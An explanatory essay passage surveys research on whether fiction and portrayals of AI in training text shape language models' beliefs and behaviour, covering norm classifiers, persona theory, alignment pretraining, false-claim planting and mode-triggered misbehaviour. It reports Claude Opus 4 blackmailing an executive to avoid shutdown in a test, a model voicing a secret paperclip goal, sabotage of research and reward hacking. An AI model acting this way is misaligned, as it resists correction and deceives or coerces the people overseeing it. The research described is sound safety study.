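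Experiments by Slocum and colleagues suggest that a model could learn such conventions as fact. Plausible false claims were easier to plant, and the model typically began to accept a claim after between 2,000 and 10,000 documents. Varied documents also made it more likely to apply the claim in related situations. A convention of police dramas can be plausible, and thousands of different stories can repeat it. But a story usually shows something happening without stating that it normally happens, and documents that supported a claim only vaguely worked less well. A general corpus also contains real court reports and medical textbooks that might contradict the fiction.

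All four models in the American survey test rated a kiss at the cinema too leniently. This may be an actual case of models mixing fiction with fact, but the link to books and films is a guess.

Researchers could test whether fiction influences models' factual answers by asking them, without mentioning fiction, how often police officers fire their guns or how often patients survive resuscitation. They could then compare the answers with official statistics and with counts from novels and scripts. Errors in the direction of the fiction would suggest that it had an influence, but news reports also overrepresent shootings and dramatic rescues, so they could cause the same errors.

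A controlled experiment could test whether models keep fiction apart from fact. Researchers would invent a plausible hospital procedure and train three copies of one model on different texts about it. The first copy would get realistic stories in which the staff follow the procedure, the second would get the same stories with a note that they are fiction, and the third would get factual reports of the procedure. If the first copy later described the procedure as real about as often as the third, the model would have treated fiction as evidence. If the second copy described it as real much less often than the first, labelling fiction in the corpus would be a simple remedy.

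## Whether patterns from fiction shape how models act

A program can contain information about how people usually behave without behaving that way itself. Quixote linked that information to behavior by rewarding an agent whenever it did what came next in the stories. In a language model the link is more direct, because the model acts by writing. A model with access to an email account sends a message by writing a command that another program carries out. The command continues the text so far, just as the next line of a story would. A model that has learned what characters do in a certain kind of plot might therefore do the same with a real email account.

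Stories about AI are the most important case. Until recently there were hardly any real AI assistants to write about, so most accounts of how one would behave came from novels and films. Reporting bias makes this imbalance worse, because people rarely write about the computers they switch off every day without incident.

### Learning norms from a comic strip

Quixote's method had no step for telling a hero from a robber. Riedl, Harrison and their colleagues later used *Goofus & Gallant*, a comic strip from the American children's magazine *Highlights* in which Gallant always behaves properly and Goofus never does. In *Learning Norms from Stories*, Frazier, Al Nahian and colleagues (2019) took 1,387 sentences from strips published between 1995 and 2017 and replaced the characters' names with pronouns. They trained BERT on half of the sentences to classify the behaviour as normative (in line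 with social norms) or non-normative.

BERT classified 90.8% of the other half correctly. Twenty people who tried the task agreed with the strip 81.8% of the time, but they had not trained on it.

The classifier did less well on other fiction. On sentences from *Plotto*, an old catalogue of plots for writers, it scored 74.1% without further training. Judging by the published figures, about three quarters of those sentences had the same label, so a program that always gave that label would have done equally well. On summaries of science-fiction plots, the best model scored 73.1%, while always giving the more common label would have scored about 63%. Further training on labelled sentences from each source raised the best scores to 83.8% on *Plotto* and 87.4% on the science-fiction summaries.

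Peng, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Reducing Non-Normative Text Generation from Language Models*, used classifiers of this kind to change what GPT-2 wrote. GPT-2 continued sentences from stories, and the training program penalised it when a classifier labelled a continuation "non-normative". The table shows the share of continuations that human raters considered non-normative.

| Source of the stories | Before | After | Reduction |
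|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday life | 58% | 23% | 61% |
| *Plotto* | 73% | 53% | 27% |
| Science fiction | 27% | 18% | 31% |

The largest reduction came from a classifier trained on labels the researchers had collected themselves, not on the comic strip. They trained it because the comic strip classifier worked poorly on the everyday stories. The classifiers also judged each sentence without its context, even though lying to a murderer, for example, is different from lying to a friend.

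GPT-2 learned to describe bad behaviour less often, which isn't the same as behaving better. A model that never described a robbery might still help someone commit one, and would be useless for writing crime novels. *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior* (2021) dealt more directly with behaviour, using the comic-strip classifier to influence the actions of agents that also had tasks to complete. In *Story Shaping* (Peng, Cui and colleagues, 2023), an agent in a text-based game rewarded itself for making its world resemble the one in an example story. In all of this research, people chose the stories or the labels.

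### Which character is the model playing?

A base model continues whatever character the text sets up, including villains. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) explain that predicting a story requires predicting what its characters want. In one of their examples, a woman asks a former colleague to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants too. The base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5, made by the researchers' employer, Anthropic, continues the story with him writing a lukewarm reference. This is a reasonable prediction about the story and doesn't mean that the model approves of what he does.

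Marks and colleagues suggest that post-training refines one of these characters, the Assistant, which then answers users. Each training example is evidence about what sort of character the Assistant is. This would explain why training a model to put security holes that users didn't ask for in code can also make it say it wants to harm people.

Suppose that 1% of the programmers a model could imitate are malicious. A malicious programmer adds a security hole half the time, and a well-meaning one does so 1% of the time. After one unrequested hole, the probability that the programmer is malicious is

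0.01 × 0.5 / (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.01) = 34%

If the user asks for a security hole, both kinds of programmer write it, so the probability stays at 1%. This matches real training, where the same insecure code doesn't make the model broadly malicious if the prompts request it.

Descriptions alone can also change what a model does. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model was trained on many versions of the statement that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When later told to act as Pangolin, the model responded in German, although its training had included no examples of Pangolin doing so. In much the same way, a novel could presumably teach a model how an AI behaves.

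In their most striking example, Marks and colleagues began Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a sentence about not revealing its secret goal, and the model went on to write that the goal was making paperclips. An AI that turns everything into paperclips is a standard example in writing about AI takeover. The researchers find it extremely implausible that post-training had encouraged this goal, and the detail is so specific that it's hard to think of a source other than such writing. But they had supplied the idea of a secret goal themselves, and the paperclip example appears in essays as well as fiction.

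The Terminator and HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, have been called bad role models, but fiction also has plenty of decent characters. *The Storyteller in the Model* (2026) cites research suggesting that the storytelling patterns in training text bias models towards prosocial roles. Even if models imitate fiction, it isn't obvious that removing all of it from their training text would make them behave better.

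### Changing how training text portrays AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch in *Alignment Pretraining* to test whether portrayals of AI affect how models behave. The models had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on about 550 billion tokens. One trained on ordinary web text. For another, the researchers filtered out text about AI and about hostile non-human minds, about 9% of the pretraining data. Other models received the ordinary text plus generated documents, about 1% of the total, in which AIs behaved either well or badly when the stakes were high. These documents included news articles, research papers, science fiction and film summaries.

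The test had 4,174 questions, each with an acceptable action and a misaligned one. In one question, the model is designing its successor. It can give the successor the goals the developers specified or make it secretly loyal to the model's own goals. For 2,671 of the questions, the researchers had generated thousands of documents about similar situations. The other 1,503 had no matching documents.

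The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices. In the last column, the prompt told the post-trained models that they were AI assistants.

| Text about AI in training | Base model, matching documents | Base model, no matching documents | After post-training, matching documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 44.7 | 39.6 | 41.0 |
| Filtered out | 30.9 | 21.7 | 31.4 |
| Bad behaviour added throughout | 50.8 | 40.1 | 26.8 |
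| Bad behaviour added at the end | 73.5 | 67.9 | 47.5 |
| Good behaviour added throughout | 9.2 | 5.9 | 12.4 |
| Good behaviour added at the end | 0.9 | 0.6 | 14.4 |

The results for good behaviour are strong. The documents greatly reduced misaligned choices, even on questions they didn't cover, and most of the improvement remained after post-training. They also slightly lowered average scores on seven tests of general ability, by two to four percentage points.

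The harm from bad portrayals is less clear. With two options, guessing would produce 50% misaligned choices, so the base models that scored 44.7% and 50.8% may have had little preference either way. Only the documents added at the end clearly pushed a model towards misaligned choices. When the researchers spread documents about bad behaviour throughout training, the post-trained model made fewer misaligned choices than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest it may be easier to train a model out of behaviour it already knows well. They ran each version only once, so chance could explain some of the smaller differences.

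The experiment also can't isolate the effect of fiction, because the filter removed factual text about AI along with the novels, and the generated documents mixed stories with reports. The researchers did test stories separately. They rewrote public-domain novels to include a kind AI, giving Huckleberry Finn, for example, a cheerful and steadfast AI companion. They also generated almost 29,000 stories about a virtuous character. Both collections worked much less well than the documents about high-stakes decisions.

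Much of the text in stories describes scenery and other characters, which may weaken the lesson. A small model may also fail to connect Huck's companion with a question about designing a successor.

Multiple-choice answers imperfectly predict what a model does when it can act. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes a follow-up with the same documents. Training on portrayals of bad behaviour made a model's answers worse in situations close to those in the documents, but the effect tended to disappear after post-training for reasoning. In more realistic chat and agent tests, training on good or bad portrayals made little difference.

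In another experiment, Young and others from Tice's group trained Nemotron 120B, a much larger model, on documents about AIs that misbehave only in a special mode. The model then misbehaved only in that mode. Portrayals of AI can therefore affect the behaviour of large models, but the OpenAI result suggests that the effect may not last through modern post-training.

### Did evil AIs in fiction cause the blackmail?

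The best-known incident that people have blamed on fiction took place in a 2025 test, in which Anthropic researchers put Claude Opus 4 in charge of email at an imaginary company. The messages revealed that an executive was going to shut the model down, and implied that he was having an affair. The researchers had told the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. The model resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of runs.

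In May 2026, Anthropic said on X that it believed the original source was internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation. The Indian Express' *Anthropic says internet posts about 'Evil AI' behind Claude's blackmail threats* quotes the post. The company's technical account, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), *Teaching Claude Why*, considers three possible causes:

- The training meant to make Claude helpful, honest and harmless accidentally encouraged blackmail.
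- Training for other abilities had this side effect.
- The safety training didn't cover such situations, so the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining.

Kutasov and colleagues think the third is largely responsible. Safety training for Claude 4 had consisted mostly of ordinary chats, in which the model couldn't send emails or use other tools. They suggest that the model treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and continued it with AI behavior it had most likely learned from science fiction.

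To test this, Kutasov and colleagues trained a base model further on 14 million tokens of stories in which an AI follows Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should think and behave. Misbehaviour fell significantly, although the stories weren't written with blackmail in mind. In a larger experiment, training on such stories and documents about the constitution cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Adding about 12,000 stories that emphasised good mental health, such as staying calm in a difficult conversation, reduced misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3 compared with the other documents alone. They aren't sure the emphasis on mental health mattered, and say any stories about kind, ethical AIs might have worked.

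These stories were clearly fictional, so fiction can evidently influence a model's behaviour even when the model can recognise it as fiction. The results are also much better than those from the rewritten novels in *Alignment Pretraining*. Anthropic's models were more capable, and its stories described the AI's reasons as well as its actions, but no experiment has compared the two sets of stories on the same model.

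All this is good evidence that portrayals of AI can change behaviour. It is much weaker evidence that science fiction caused the blackmail, because training without stories worked at least as well. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on three million tokens of chats in which users asked for advice about ethical dilemmas. Across three tests that included blackmail, misbehaviour fell from 22% to about 1%. This doesn't show that Claude blackmailed Johnson because it had given too little advice, and the success of training on stories doesn't identify the cause either.

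They also found that Claude Sonnet 4 was more likely to sabotage cancer research in a test if the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. This suggests that safety training had attached good behaviour to the character called Claude. The result doesn't show where the model learned the bad behaviour, which could have come from science fiction, thrillers about people or news reports.

*Anthropic's focus on hyperstition*, a blog post, similarly criticises Anthropic for presenting vaguely related research as evidence of hyperstition, the idea that writing about misaligned AI helps to bring it about. But the critic also thinks that role-play learned in pretraining probably does cause some misbehaviour in current models. Both points seem right.

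A more direct test would be to remove only the fiction about AI from a model's pretraining text, keep everything else the same and repeat the Summit Bridge scenario. Neither company has reported doing this. It would be expensive with a model as large as Claude, and the filter would have to distinguish stories about AI from factual writing about it.

### Rewards, plots and goals

Anthropic's case against reward training as the cause of the misbehaviour is incomplete. Anthropic's shorter public account, *Teaching Claude why*, describes a scaled-down version of post-training on a smaller model. Misbehaviour decreased slightly, so this training wasn't creating the problem. But the run focused on alignment data and included little training for other abilities, such as coding, so it can't rule out that training as the cause.

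Rewards can produce bad behaviour. Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Deliberately Trained an Extremely Misaligned, Reward-Seeking AI*, reports on a model that Anthropic trained to be misaligned in this way. The effect of rewards can also depend on what a model has read. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) summarises a 2025 study in which learning to exploit flaws in the reward system led to wider misbehaviour. Training on documents that broke the association between such cheating and being bad eliminated this wider misbehaviour. The rewards taught the model to cheat, but what it associated with cheating apparently determined whether it misbehaved in other ways.

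The plot of the test may also have suggested blackmail. Most readers who found a planned shutdown and a secret affair in the same mailbox would expect the two to be connected. A member of Anthropic's alignment team, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), said the aim was to have results to describe to policymakers that were "visceral enough to land with people". In its 2025 report on the test, which Willison also quotes, Anthropic said it knew of no such behaviour in real use.

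Blackmail over an affair is a familiar plot in stories about people, so the model could have followed fiction without imitating any fictional AI. Researchers could check this by giving a base model the same emails, but with the AI replaced by a human employee about to lose his job. If the employee blackmails Johnson about as often as the AI does, stories about evil machines probably have little effect on how often the AI blackmails him.

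The third explanation is ordinary goal pursuit. In a transcript that Kutasov and colleagues published, the model reasons that its goal is to serve American interests and that it can't do so once decommissioned, so it must prevent the shutdown. It then picks the affair as its most effective leverage. Someone who had never seen a film about AI could reach the same conclusion from the instructions and the emails.

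Such reasoning doesn't rule out imitation, because fictional computers often justify themselves in the same way. If the scenarios differed only in the AI's name, the effect of the name also suggests that goals aren't the whole explanation. The three explanations are compatible. A model might pursue the goal in its instructions, take the idea of blackmail from a familiar plot, and go through with it because its safety training had covered only chats.

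Geodesic Research, the group behind *Alignment Pretraining*, now says that reinforcement learning on long tasks may be the most critical source of misalignment, and that misalignment learned at that stage may be difficult to remove. Its research now aims to give models good behaviour before this training begins and to make that behaviour last through it.
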